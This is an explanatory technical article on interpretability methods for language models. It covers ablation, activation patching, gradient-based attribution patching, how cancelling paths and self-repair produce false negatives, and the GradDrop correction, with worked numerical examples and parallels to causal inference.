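# Cancelling paths and self-repair in gradient-based estimates of ablation effects

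## Measuring a component's importance by ablation and by gradient

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Much of this work concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It often begins by finding which of a model's many internal parts matter for a particular prediction, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find them, researchers replace one part's output during a run and measure how much the prediction changes. That takes a separate run for every part, so in large models they often estimate all the effects together from a gradient, the set of derivatives computed in one backward pass through the network. This takes far less computation, but some of the estimates are badly wrong.

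### The residual stream

Language models such as GPT-3 are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, called an embedding, and pass it through a stack of layers. Attention layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers contain neurons, which process each position separately. Many later papers have adopted the description of this architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. This running sum is called the residual stream, and layers are said to "read" from it and "write" to it. The heads within an attention layer write independently, so the layer's output is the sum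 of their outputs.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream (normalization) and multiplies it by a matrix to produce one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. As long as the scale factor in the normalization stays fixed, each logit is a sum of contributions from the layers, a property that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) relied on in *The Hydra Effect*. A component (any part that an experimenter can replace on its own, such as a layer, a head or a neuron) can therefore affect a logit both directly, through what it writes to the stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers read and so what they write.

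### Ablation and activation patching

An ablation replaces a component's output with another value and lets the rest of the model run on. Three replacement values are common:

- Zero ablation uses zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the component's actual output on some other prompt.

A component's measured importance depends on what replaces its output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separated two ways in which a replacement does damage. It deletes information that later layers need, and it can also insert false information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. They call the insertion "spoofing". To measure its effect, they searched for the constant that hurts the model least and compared it with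 the usual replacements. They tested this on indirect object identification, where GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median head or MLP layer, the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Most of the damage that the usual ablations measure on this task therefore comes from misleading later layers.

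Activation patching takes the replacement from a prompt chosen for the purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure with the Colosseum example:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations (the values its components output).
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
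3. Record how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change.
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

Both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location. Components that process only these shared features have nearly the same activation on both prompts, so patching them changes little. Patching therefore identifies the components that handle *which* landmark it is.

What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Putting activations from the contrasting prompt into the original, "clean" run ("noising") tests which components are necessary for the behaviour. Putting clean activations into the contrasting run ("denoising") tests which are sufficient to restore it. The two tests can disagree. If either of two components is enough to produce the right answer, noising them one at a time has no effect and finds neither, while denoising finds both. AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues,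 2024), the most detailed study of the gradient-estimate failures discussed here, uses noising, and the definitions below follow it.

An experiment also needs a metric, a single number computed from the model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". It doesn't change when both logits rise equally, and it is close to a linear function of the residual stream. The log probability of the right answer barely changes once that probability is close to 1. Raw probability is worse, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Kramár and colleagues nevertheless chose the negative log probability, noting that the logit difference might make a linear estimate look too accurate and that it depends on which wrong answer the experimenter picks.

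### Total, direct and indirect effects

Write L(x) for the metric on the clean prompt x, n(x) for a component's activation on that prompt, and n′ for the replacement. The notation do(n ← n′) means that the experimenter sets the component to n′ by hand, whatever its inputs. Let M stand for all later components, M(x) for their values in the clean run, and M′ for the values they take once n′ is in place. Then:

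- Total effect = L(x | do(n ← n′)) − L(x)
- Direct effect = L(x | do(n ← n′, M ← M(x))) − L(x)
- Indirect effect = L(x | do(n ← n(x), M ← M′)) − L(x)

Every effect is the metric after the intervention minus the metric before it. If the metric rises as the model's output shifts toward the right answer, a negative effect means that the component had been supporting that answer.

The definitions come from Pearl (2013), *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper on causal inference that dates from 2001. One of its examples is a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely, so the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Such effects are hard to measure in medicine because that requires observing the same patient with and without the treatment. Experiments on language models avoid this difficulty because the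 experimenter can rerun the same prompt and set any internal value.

A two-layer toy network shows the three effects numerically. The stream starts at 1, and layer one adds 2, bringing it to 3. Layer two adds the amount by which the stream exceeds 2, or nothing if the stream is below 2, so here it adds 1. The output, which is also the metric, is 4. The ablation then replaces layer one's output with zero.

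| Run | Layer one writes | Layer two writes | Metric | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 1 | 4 | |
| Total effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Direct effect | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Indirect effect | 2 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

In the direct-effect run, the experimenter holds layer two's output at 1, even though the stream no longer exceeds 2. In the indirect-effect run, layer one keeps its clean output, and the experimenter sets layer two's output to what it would be after the ablation.

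The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because the output is a simple sum. Pearl warns that subtracting the direct effect from the total gives the indirect effect only in linear systems, so the indirect effect needs its own definition. In a real transformer, the final normalization makes the effects somewhat non-additive, and a metric such as log probability makes them more so.

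The direct effect is easy to compute for every component from a single run, but it misses any component that works by passing information to other components. For example, a head at an early token position has zero direct effect on the prediction at the last position, however much the answer depends on it. Kramár and colleagues therefore used the total effect as the ground truth for estimates. They acknowledged as a drawback that the total effect gives less weight to a component when later components compensate for its loss, a response known as self-repair.

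### Estimating the total effect from a gradient

Treat the metric as a function F of one component's activation, with earlier layers fixed and later layers free to respond. Let a be the clean activation and a′ the replacement. The Taylor expansion of F around a is

F(a′) = F(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇F(a) + terms in the square and higher powers of (a′ − a).

Dropping the higher terms and moving F(a) to the left gives

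total effect = F(a′) − F(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇F(a).

The right-hand side is the component's linear score: the replacement activation minus the clean activation, multiplied by the gradient. For a vector, the multiplication is a dot product. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced the method under that name as a fast approximation to activation patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains that the method's error consists entirely of the dropped terms.

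In the toy network, a small increase in layer one's output raises the metric by the same amount through the stream and by the same amount again through layer two, so the gradient is 1 + 1 = 2. Ablation changes the activation by −2, which gives a linear score of −4, whereas the true total effect is −3. The estimate is too large because layer two stops responding halfway through the change, once layer one's output falls below 1, and the gradient at the clean activation doesn't account for this. The gradient also combines the two routes into a single number, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

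Attribution patching is attractive because it takes little compute. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, whereas patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. Nanda compared the two methods for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching each head at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, counting a backward pass as two, or some 30,000 times less compute. The gap is far wider for neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes (one neuron at one position) in Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Averaging over many prompts multiplies the compute further.

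The method is still in regular use. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports linear scores for every MLP neuron but subtracts in the opposite order, which flips the signs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a related method that takes more compute, averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

Nanda compared the scores with real patching on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They matched well for the outputs of heads and of most layers, but badly for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream as a whole, where the replacement is a large change and there is little reason to expect a linear approximation to hold. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored the connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The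 scores correlated weakly with the effects measured by real patching (R² = 0.27) and were roughly twice as large. The ranking was evidently still useful, because across three tasks, keeping the highest-scoring connections recovered the circuits that earlier researchers had mapped by hand better overall than an established method based on real patching did.

Syed and colleagues also point out that the method fails completely when the metric is the divergence between the model's output and its own clean output. This divergence is at its minimum on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every component scores zero.

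### False positives and false negatives

In practice, the linear score is used to decide which nodes to patch. Kramár and colleagues rank the nodes by the absolute value of their scores, then patch them in descending order, a step they call verification. A false positive, a node with a large score but a small true effect, wastes one forward pass, since that pass reveals the small effect.

A false negative has a large true effect and a small score. It may sit anywhere in the long tail of the ranking, and its score doesn't distinguish it from the many nodes there that do nothing. Verifying the top thousand nodes in the Chinchilla example would leave practically all of the 2.7 billion unmeasured. Verifying every node would find the false negative, but *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) observes that this would also require the computation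 the method was meant to avoid. The paper treats verifying the largest scores as a strong baseline for a limited budget, but false negatives are, almost by definition, not among those scores.

As a partial safeguard, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the nodes, many nodes at a time, and use the results to calculate an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect of any node missing from the top of the ranking. More samples tighten the bound.

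Some false negatives come from saturated attention and are easy to correct. When a head already places nearly all its attention on one token, the softmax is flat, so the gradient through it is close to zero even if the replacement would redirect the attention entirely. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and apply the linear approximation only to the steps after that, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all heads together.

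Cancellation can also cause false negatives. When a component's effects along different paths have opposite signs and nearly offset each other, a small error in estimating one of them can leave the linear score near zero even though the component's total effect is substantial. Self-repair distorts the ablation measurement that the score is supposed to match. After a real ablation, later components can compensate for part of what was removed, so the total effect understates what the component contributed to the intact model.

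## Paths whose effects cancel

A change in one component's output can affect the prediction along many paths, because any later layer can take it as input and change its own output. Backpropagation adds up the effects on the metric along all these paths and returns only the sum. When the effects have opposite signs, the sum can be far smaller in magnitude than the individual effects.

### The gradient as a sum over paths

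Each layer adds its output to the stream that it reads. If the stream entering a layer changes slightly, the stream leaving it changes by the same amount, plus whatever change this causes in the layer's own output. Write J for the derivative of a layer's output with respect to the stream entering it. The derivative across the whole layer is then 1 + J, and the chain rule multiplies these factors together. For a component followed by two layers, A and B, with the final stream itself as the metric,

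gradient = (1 + J_A)(1 + J_B) = 1 + J_A + J_B + J_A·J_B.

In a real model the J's are matrices and their order matters, but the expansion works the same way. Each term corresponds to a path, the set of later layers the change passes through. The 1 is the direct path, which skips both layers.

*Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (Fagnou, Caillon et al., 2025) proves that in any network with residual connections, including transformers, the gradient is the sum of the gradients along every path. Each path either goes through a layer or skips it, so L layers give 2^L paths. A model with 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers has about 16.8 million paths, most of which contribute little. To speed up training, Fagnou and colleagues kept only the paths that pass through a few layers, and the result was close to the exact gradient.

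Kramár and colleagues apply the same expansion to the linear score. Let S contain every subset of the layers after the component's own, including the empty set, and let ∇_s be the gradient along path s. Then

linear score = Σ over s in S of (n′ − n) · ∇_s.

Each term is one path's contribution. Suppose a patch changes the component's activation by −5, and that J_A = −0.8 and J_B = −0.5:

| Path | Gradient along it | Contribution to the score |
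|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | −5.0 |
| Through A only | −0.8 | +4.0 |
| Through B only | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| Through A, then B | +0.4 | −2.0 |
| Sum | 0.1 | −0.5 |

The direct effect is −5.0, the three indirect paths add up to +4.5, and the total is −0.5. The negative J's mean that both layers write in the opposite direction to what they read. McGrath and colleagues observed this pattern, called erasure, in the late MLP layers of a real model.

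Listing paths by layer is still fairly coarse, because opposing contributions from heads or neurons within a layer can cancel before they appear in the table. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, measures cancellation with a ratio, the square of the contributions' sum divided by the sum of their squares. Contributions with random signs give 1 on average, and cancellation pushes the ratio below 1. For the four paths above, it is about 0.005. The ratio depends on how one divides the network. In an image classifier, Shu treated the 512 channels of the final layer first as separate units and then as two groups, split by the sign of their output weights. On 248 of 444 images, the separate channels reinforced one another overall while the two groups partly cancelled.

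### Exact cancellation and near-cancellation

In a linear network, the linear score is accurate even when paths cancel exactly. Suppose J_A = −1, so that layer A subtracts exactly what the component wrote. The gradient is then (1 − 1)(1 + J_B) = 0 for any J_B. Derivatives in a linear network are the same everywhere, so a real patch also changes the metric by zero. The zero score therefore matches the total effect and isn't a false negative.

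Near-cancellation also causes no error if the network is linear. In the table above, the score and the total effect are both −0.5. Errors arise when later layers are nonlinear, because the gradient does not accurately predict how they respond to a change of this size.

Most of the estimation error is in the indirect effect. The direct path consists of additions to the residual stream, which are linear, followed by the final normalization and the metric, which are often close to linear. Zhang and Wang traced the main error of attribution patching to how the network responds downstream of the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of that response was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

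Suppose the gradient estimate is correct for the direct effect of −5.0 but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving +4.95 instead of +4.5. The score is then −0.05, a tenth of the true total of −0.5.

The general rule takes two lines. Let D be the direct effect, N the indirect effect and T = D + N the total, and let the gradient misstate N by a fraction ε:

score = D + (1 + ε)N = T + εN

relative error = |score − T| / |T| = |ε| · |N| / |T|.

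The relative error in the total effect is the path error multiplied by the ratio of the indirect effect to the total. In the example this ratio is 4.5/0.5 = 9, so a 10% error becomes a 90% error. The error grows only because it affects the direct and indirect effects unequally. If the gradient also overstated the direct effect by 10%, the score would be −0.55, which is only 10% off.

Different path errors give very different scores for the same component:

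| Error in the indirect part | Linear score (true total −0.5) |
|---|---|
| −10% | −0.95 |
| 0 | −0.50 |
| +10% | −0.05 |
| +11.1% | 0 |
| +20% | +0.40 |

Near-cancellation makes the score unreliable in both directions, but it produces a severe false negative only when the error falls within a narrow range. The gradient has to overstate the indirect part by between 10% and 12.2% for the score to be a tenth of the true size or less. An overstatement of 20% gives the wrong sign but roughly the right size, so a ranking by absolute value would still place the component near its correct position. This may be why severe false negatives are rare even if opposing paths are common.

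Zhang and Wang flag unreliable scores by dividing an estimate of the error by the score. This method fails for scores near zero, and the division is impossible when the score is exactly zero. For such components, they recommend a bound on the absolute error.

### The direct effect ratio

Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the false negatives they saw by computing a direct effect ratio, the size of a component's direct effect divided by the size of its total effect. The component in the example has a ratio of 10. If the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, a ratio above 1 means the indirect effect opposes the direct one.

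One experiment tested the MLP neurons of the language model Pythia-12B on a prompt that gives the city Barcelona and asks for its country. The replacement activations came from the same prompt with Beijing as the city. The linear score ranked some neurons with large true effects far too low. GradDrop, which recomputes the score with one layer's gradient removed at a time, raised their ranks sharply. The linear score's three worst misses among these neurons had direct effect ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect.

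The neurons with ratios of 5.35 and 12.2 fit the near-cancellation account well. By the rule above, at a ratio of 12.2, an error of 8% or 9% in the indirect part is enough to bring the score to zero, depending on whether the direct effect and the total share a sign. At a ratio of 5.35, the error needed is 16% or 23%. Errors of that size are plausible for a linear approximation to many nonlinear layers.

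The neuron with a ratio of 0 needs a different explanation, because it has no direct effect for its indirect effects to cancel. Kramár and colleagues note only that the direct effect is absent. But if all of the neuron's paths had the same sign, removing some of them could only shrink its score. GradDrop raised the estimate, so some of the indirect paths were probably cancelling others. The direct effect ratio can't detect this because it compares only the direct path with the total, so a low ratio doesn't rule out cancellation in a component's score.

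Three neurons on one pair of prompts make the mechanism credible, but they are little evidence of how often it occurs. Shu tests it differently, on more inputs. If a group of units opposes the rest of the network's response to an edit of the input, weakening that group should make the edit's effect *larger*. Shu identified such groups on one set of inputs, then reduced their response by 10% on new inputs, in two small language models (Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B) and an image model. The edit's effect grew, as predicted. (In the example above, shrinking the +4.5 by 10% would likewise move the total from −0.5 to −0.95.) These groups are parts of the response to an edited input, not paths from a single component, so the result doesn't give a rate of false negatives. But it suggests that opposing contributions in language models are regular enough to predict on new inputs.

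### Cancellation between prompts

Researchers usually want to know a component's importance over a set of prompts, and its effects on different prompts can also cancel when they are averaged. Suppose patching a component raises the metric by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half. The average score would be zero even if the linear score were exactly right on every prompt.

The remedy is to take the absolute value of each prompt's score before averaging, which gives 3. Kramár and colleagues do this, and they checked whether it was needed by patching components on 120 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. For each component they computed

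cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|,

which is 0 if every effect has the same sign and 1 if the effects cancel completely. They found that cancellation between prompts was frequent, though they didn't test how many false negatives the absolute values prevent.

The remedy can produce false positives. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its *average* effect, so the component with effects of +3 and −3 has a true contribution of zero but gets a score of 3. They can accept such errors because the verification step exposes them.

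Scores can also cancel within a single prompt when they are summed over token positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) scored the connections between components of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They ranked the connections once by summing absolute scores and once by summing signed scores over each prompt's positions before taking absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17.1%, while lists made by the same method from different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that 7–13% of the summed absolute scores cancel across positions in five models. This percentage measures the overall loss rather than the change in ranking, and a modest overall loss can still change which connections rank highest.

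Taking absolute values of the prompts' scores can't undo cancellation between paths, because the backward pass has already added the paths together in each score. Path errors can't be counted on to average out over many prompts either. Zhang and colleagues found that a component's errors tend to recur from prompt to prompt, mostly with the same sign. This is compatible with Kramár and colleagues' finding that misses due to cancellation depend heavily on the particular pair of prompts, because the error εN can stay much the same while the true total T varies. The score is close to zero only on prompts where the two offset each other, so a component missed on one prompt can still rank high on the next.

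### Whether a component with cancelling effects is important

One might object that all this worry is misplaced, since a component whose effects cancel does not matter anyway. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A component is important for a behaviour to the extent that removing it changes the behaviour.
2. The total effect measures that change.
3. A component whose effects cancel has a tiny total effect.
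4. Therefore it is unimportant, and a method that overlooks it loses nothing.

Premise 3 is ambiguous because a total effect of −0.5 is tiny next to the component's own direct effect of −5.0 but may be large next to the effects of other components, most of which do almost nothing on a given prompt. The misses that Kramár and colleagues highlighted were neurons that ranked high by true effect and low by linear score. The objection does not justify missing these neurons. It holds only where the total effect is small by any standard, as in exact cancellation.

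Even there, premise 1 doesn't specify which prompts to use or what state the network is in when the component is removed. In the four-path example, holding layer A at its clean output removes both paths through A and leaves −5.0 + 2.5 = −2.5, so the same component now has five times the effect. An automated search that ablates one component after another could therefore discard the component early as unimportant and later remove layer A, at which point the component would have been important. McGrath and colleagues raise a related concern that total effect, when used to choose ablations, doesn't fully reflect how the intact network computes.

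The balance can also shift with the prompt. Shu made the same edit to Qwen2.5's internal representation of how two names relate, kept the same pair of answer words, and changed only how the prompt presented the question. The edit's average effect on the choice between the answers went from +0.0065 to −0.0018 logits. These effects are very small and come from an edit rather than a single component, but the change of sign shows that later layers can process the same signal differently depending on the prompt.

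A defender of the objection can answer that one should measure the total effect on those other prompts, or after those other edits, where it will be large. This seems right for some purposes. If the question is what happens when someone removes this one component on this one prompt, the total effect is the answer and the cancelling paths are irrelevant. But much of mechanistic interpretability aims to explain how the model arrives at its output. For such an explanation, a component with a direct effect of −5.0, of which later layers offset 4.5, is very different from one with a direct effect of −0.5 that nothing later responds to, even though both have a total effect of −0.5. McGrath and colleagues leave open how to divide responsibility for an output when later parts of the network offset earlier ones, and suggest approaching the question through formal theories of actual causation.

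Another response is to reject premise 2 and rank components by direct effect. Kramár and colleagues point out that attribution patching would then be unnecessary, but the ranking would miss every component that affects the output only through other components. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing reward models (models that score a response instead of predicting text), shows how much rankings by direct effect and by patching effect can differ. In one 32-layer reward model, on a single pair of responses, the last three MLP layers made the largest direct contributions to the score (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward), but their patching effects were close to zero. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLP layers (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09), whose direct contributions were unremarkable.

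Cancellation can't fully explain this gap. The last MLP layer has no later layer to counteract its output, so its small patching effect presumably means it writes nearly the same thing for both responses. However, a ranking by direct effect would have missed the early layers, whose replacement changed the score most.

### Cancelling paths in causal inference

Researchers in other fields knew of cancelling paths long before anyone looked for them in language models. In mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into direct and indirect parts, statisticians call it suppression when the two parts have opposite signs. The birth-control pill in Pearl's paper is an example. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) traces the example to Hesslow (1976) and gives a linear version. Let X be pill use, Z = αX be pregnancy, and Y = βZ − γX be thrombosis. The pill's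 overall effect on thrombosis is αβ − γ, which is zero when γ = αβ.

Exact cancellation is a serious problem in causal discovery, where researchers try to work out from data which variables affect which. Many methods assume *faithfulness*, meaning that if one variable affects another, the two are statistically dependent, and exact cancellation violates this assumption. In Hesslow's example, the pill and thrombosis would look unrelated, and the statistical dependencies would fit equally well with a graph in which both are separate causes of pregnancy.

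One defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would have probability zero if the strengths of the causal links were drawn at random. One reply, which carries over to language models to some extent, is that *near*-cancellation is much more common. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) shows that the exact violations form surfaces in the space of possible link strengths, defined by equations that add up products along paths. With limited data, link strengths close to such a surface are also a problem, and the region close to the surfaces can be large. Sampling noise here plays the same role as gradient error in the linear score.

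The other reply is that link strengths aren't random. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that cancellation is very likely in systems that evolved or were designed to be stable. A gene may affect another gene's expression both directly and through a third gene that compensates, so that suppressing the first gene leaves the second unchanged. The erasure that McGrath and colleagues found suggests that training can also systematically produce opposing paths in language models, even though nobody designed the models to buffer their internal signals this way.

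*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) considers a counterpart to cancellation between prompts, in which effects cancel across the values of another variable even if no paths oppose each other.

Changing the first gene alone doesn't reveal its direct link to the second, because the compensation still takes place. Mazaheri and colleagues therefore also fix the variables in between. With the compensating gene fixed, a change in the first gene can reach the second only directly, so the effect appears. Their method requires each link to be strong enough to detect, but the total effect over all paths can be zero. In simulations with ten variables and cancelling paths, the method recovered most of the structure, while two standard methods made 15 to 19 errors on graphs of about 25 links.

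Interpretability researchers measure the direct effect in a language model the same way, by holding every later component at its clean value. Their task is easier because they already know the network's graph. Cancellation hides only how strong the paths are, and they can recover this by holding later layers fixed one at a time.

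## GradDrop: recomputing the score with one layer's gradient removed

GradDrop, a correction proposed by Kramár and colleagues, blocks one layer at a time in the backward pass and recomputes all the linear scores each time. If a component's score is near zero only because the paths through one layer offset the rest, blocking that layer gives a much larger score. Using real patches to hold later layers fixed one at a time would take a separate run for every combination of component and layer.

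### The algorithm

For a model with L layers and one pair of prompts, the steps are:

1. Run both prompts and save the activations, as in ordinary attribution patching.
2. Choose a layer and run the backward pass on the clean prompt with the gradient at that layer's output set to zero. Nothing then flows back through the layer, but the gradient still flows past it along the residual stream.
3. Compute every component's linear score from this altered gradient.
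4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the L layers.
5. For each component, add up the absolute values of its L scores and divide by L − 1.

Writing s_ℓ for a component's score with layer ℓ dropped,

GradDrop score = (|s_1| + |s_2| + … + |s_L|) / (L − 1).

With several pairs of prompts, the final score is the average over the pairs.

Each s_ℓ sums the contributions of all paths that avoid layer ℓ. For a component followed by layers A and B, the full gradient is (1 + J_A)(1 + J_B). Dropping A sets J_A to 0, which leaves 1 + J_B.

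The divisor is L − 1 because one of the L scores is always zero. Dropping the component's own layer cuts off its only connection to the residual stream, including its direct path to the output. If a component has a direct effect of −0.5 and no indirect effect, each of the other L − 1 drops leaves its score at −0.5, so dividing by L − 1 gives 0.5, the correct size. Dividing by L would make it slightly too small.

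GradDrop needs no extra forward passes, since the saved activations are the same whichever layer it drops, but it does need L backward passes. Kramár and colleagues note that reusing intermediate results reduces this to (L + 1)/2, or 18.5 passes for a model with 36 layers. This works because dropping a layer changes only the gradients below it, so each pass can start at the dropped layer instead of at the output.

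### What happens to a component with cancelling effects

Take the component from the earlier example, with a direct effect of −5.0 and a true indirect effect of +4.5. The gradient overstates the indirect effect as +4.95, so the linear score is −0.05 when the true total is −0.5. Suppose that the whole indirect effect passes through a single later layer. The drops then give:

| Dropped layer | Number of such layers | Remaining score | Absolute value |
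|---|---|---|---|
| The component's own | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The mediating layer | 1 | −5.0 | 5.0 |
| Any other | L − 2 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

In a 6-layer model, the GradDrop score is (5.0 + 4 × 0.05)/5 = 1.04, and in a 36-layer model it is (5.0 + 34 × 0.05)/35 = 0.19. Both are well above 0.05, but neither is a good estimate of the true size, 0.5. With 12 layers, the score just happens to be exactly 0.5.

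The score falls with depth because only one drop exposes the cancellation, and the formula averages it with all the drops that change nothing. Spreading the indirect effect over several layers wouldn't change the GradDrop score. If five layers each carried a fifth of the +4.95 along separate paths, five drops would each expose a fifth as much.

What matters for verification is how the component ranks against others. Here it is next to two components that have the same true effect but no cancellation:

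| Component | True size | Linear score (absolute) | GradDrop, 6 layers | GradDrop, 36 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct −5.0, indirect +4.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| Direct effect only | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Indirect effect only, through one layer | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

In the deeper model, the component still ranks below equally important components, but it now ranks with those that score 0.19 rather than 0.05. In a ranking with a long tail of tiny scores, this could save many forward passes.

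GradDrop adds up the same path estimates in different combinations without making any of them more accurate, so it can't distinguish a score that is near zero by accident from one that is near zero because the total effect is near zero. If the true indirect effect were +5.0 instead of +4.5, the total effect would be zero, but every GradDrop score in the tables would stay the same, and the component would be a false positive.

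How serious a problem this is depends on the purpose of the ranking. Kramár and colleagues expect GradDrop to give components somewhat more weight than the total effect does when later layers compensate for their ablation, because one of GradDrop's terms leaves out the compensating layer's response. If that extra weight is wanted, a component with a direct effect of −5.0 may deserve a high rank even if its total effect is zero.

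### Three requirements and the arguments for them

Kramár and colleagues set three requirements for the corrected score:

- It shouldn't be much smaller than the linear score, since that could create new false negatives.
- It should usually not be much larger either, since false positives slow down verification.
- It should be much larger when the linear score is small because of cancellation.

They argue for each claim using the path sum. The argument that GradDrop won't shrink scores much assumes that most layers barely matter to most components, which they take from earlier research on residual networks. If only k later layers matter to a given component, dropping any other later layer, or any earlier one, leaves its score unchanged, so the GradDrop score is at least (L − k − 1)/(L − 1) of the linear score. With 36 layers, this guarantees 86% if k = 5 but only 14% if k = 30.

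GradDrop can raise a score well above the linear score only if the paths cancel heavily, because dropping a layer's gradient can't produce a score larger than the sum of the absolute values of all the path contributions. In a 36-layer model where five later layers matter, that sum would have to be at least 15 times the linear score for GradDrop to triple it. Kramár and colleagues call an increase of more than about threefold possible but "generally unlikely".

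This seems reasonable, and the bound is loose. In the earlier four-path example, the contributions were −5.0, +4.0, +2.5 and −2.0. Their sizes add up to 13.5, which is 27 times the linear score of 0.5, but GradDrop in a 36-layer model would raise the score only to 0.57. However, the claim is about how often strong cancellation occurs in real models, which we can't determine from the path sum. Kramár and colleagues also didn't measure how common false positives were, since verification removes them.

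The argument that GradDrop raises the scores of cancelling components is longer:

1. Assume that the linear score is much smaller than the total effect, that the total effect is much smaller than the direct effect, and that the gradient gets the direct effect about right. The estimated indirect effect must then be large and nearly opposite to the direct effect.
2. Every indirect path passes through at least one later layer, so dropping the layers one at a time removes each indirect path at least once.
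3. Add up the sizes of the changes that the drops make to the score, and let α be this sum divided by the size of the estimated indirect effect. If every indirect path passes through just one layer, α is at least 1. If some pass through several, α can be smaller. Kramár and colleagues consider a value far below 1 possible but "intuitively unlikely".
4. The GradDrop score is sure to exceed the linear score if α times the direct effect is larger than (2k + α) times the linear score, all in absolute value. They call this likely given the assumptions in step 1.

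The four-path example shows how α can fall below 1. If the gradient overstates each indirect path by 10%, the contributions become −5.0 (direct), +4.4 (through A), +2.75 (through B) and −2.2 (through A, then B), and the linear score is again −0.05. Dropping A leaves −2.25 and dropping B leaves −0.6. Each drop also removes the path through both layers, which makes the change smaller because that path has the opposite sign to the other two indirect paths. The changes are 2.20 and 0.55, so α = 2.75/4.95 = 0.56. In a 6-layer model, the GradDrop score is 0.60, which is lower than the 1.04 it would be if all the indirect effect passed through one layer, but still twelve times the magnitude of the linear score.

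The argument covers only cancellation between a direct and an indirect effect. But one of the three neurons that GradDrop rescued in Pythia-12B had no direct effect, so the correction evidently works in some cases the argument doesn't cover. Kramár and colleagues treat their experiments, not these arguments, as the real validation.

### Cancellation that GradDrop misses

Some cancelling components score near zero whichever layer GradDrop drops. Suppose an early component affects the output only through two attention heads in the same layer. The gradient-based estimate of its effect is +3 through one head and −3 through the other, so its linear score is zero. Suppose also that the second head responds less to the full patch than its gradient implies, so the true contributions are +3 and −2 and the total effect is +1. This component is a false negative that GradDrop misses. Dropping the heads'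 layer removes both contributions, and dropping any other layer leaves +3 − 3, so the GradDrop score is zero regardless of the model's depth.

Dropping one head at a time would solve this, since it would leave −3 in one pass and +3 in another. But it requires one backward pass per head, which for GPT-2 XL means 1,200 passes instead of 48. Opposing effects through the same head at different token positions could still cancel, as they can with GradDrop, because both methods zero the gradient at all positions at once.

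GradDrop also misses a component when two later layers each cancel nearly all of its effect. Let J_A = J_B = −0.99, and let the patch change the activation by −5. The gradient is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the linear score is −0.0005. Dropping either layer leaves the other to cancel 99% of the signal, which gives only −0.05. The GradDrop score in a 6-layer model is then 0.02. The true effect could still be −0.5 if each layer cancelled only 68% of a change as large as the actual patch. Here α is about 0.02, a case Kramár and colleagues thought unlikely.

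This kind of overlap may be plausible, since McGrath and colleagues found erasure in several late MLP layers, but nobody seems to have checked for it. Dropping layers in pairs would reveal the direct effect of −5.0, but a 36-layer model has 630 pairs.

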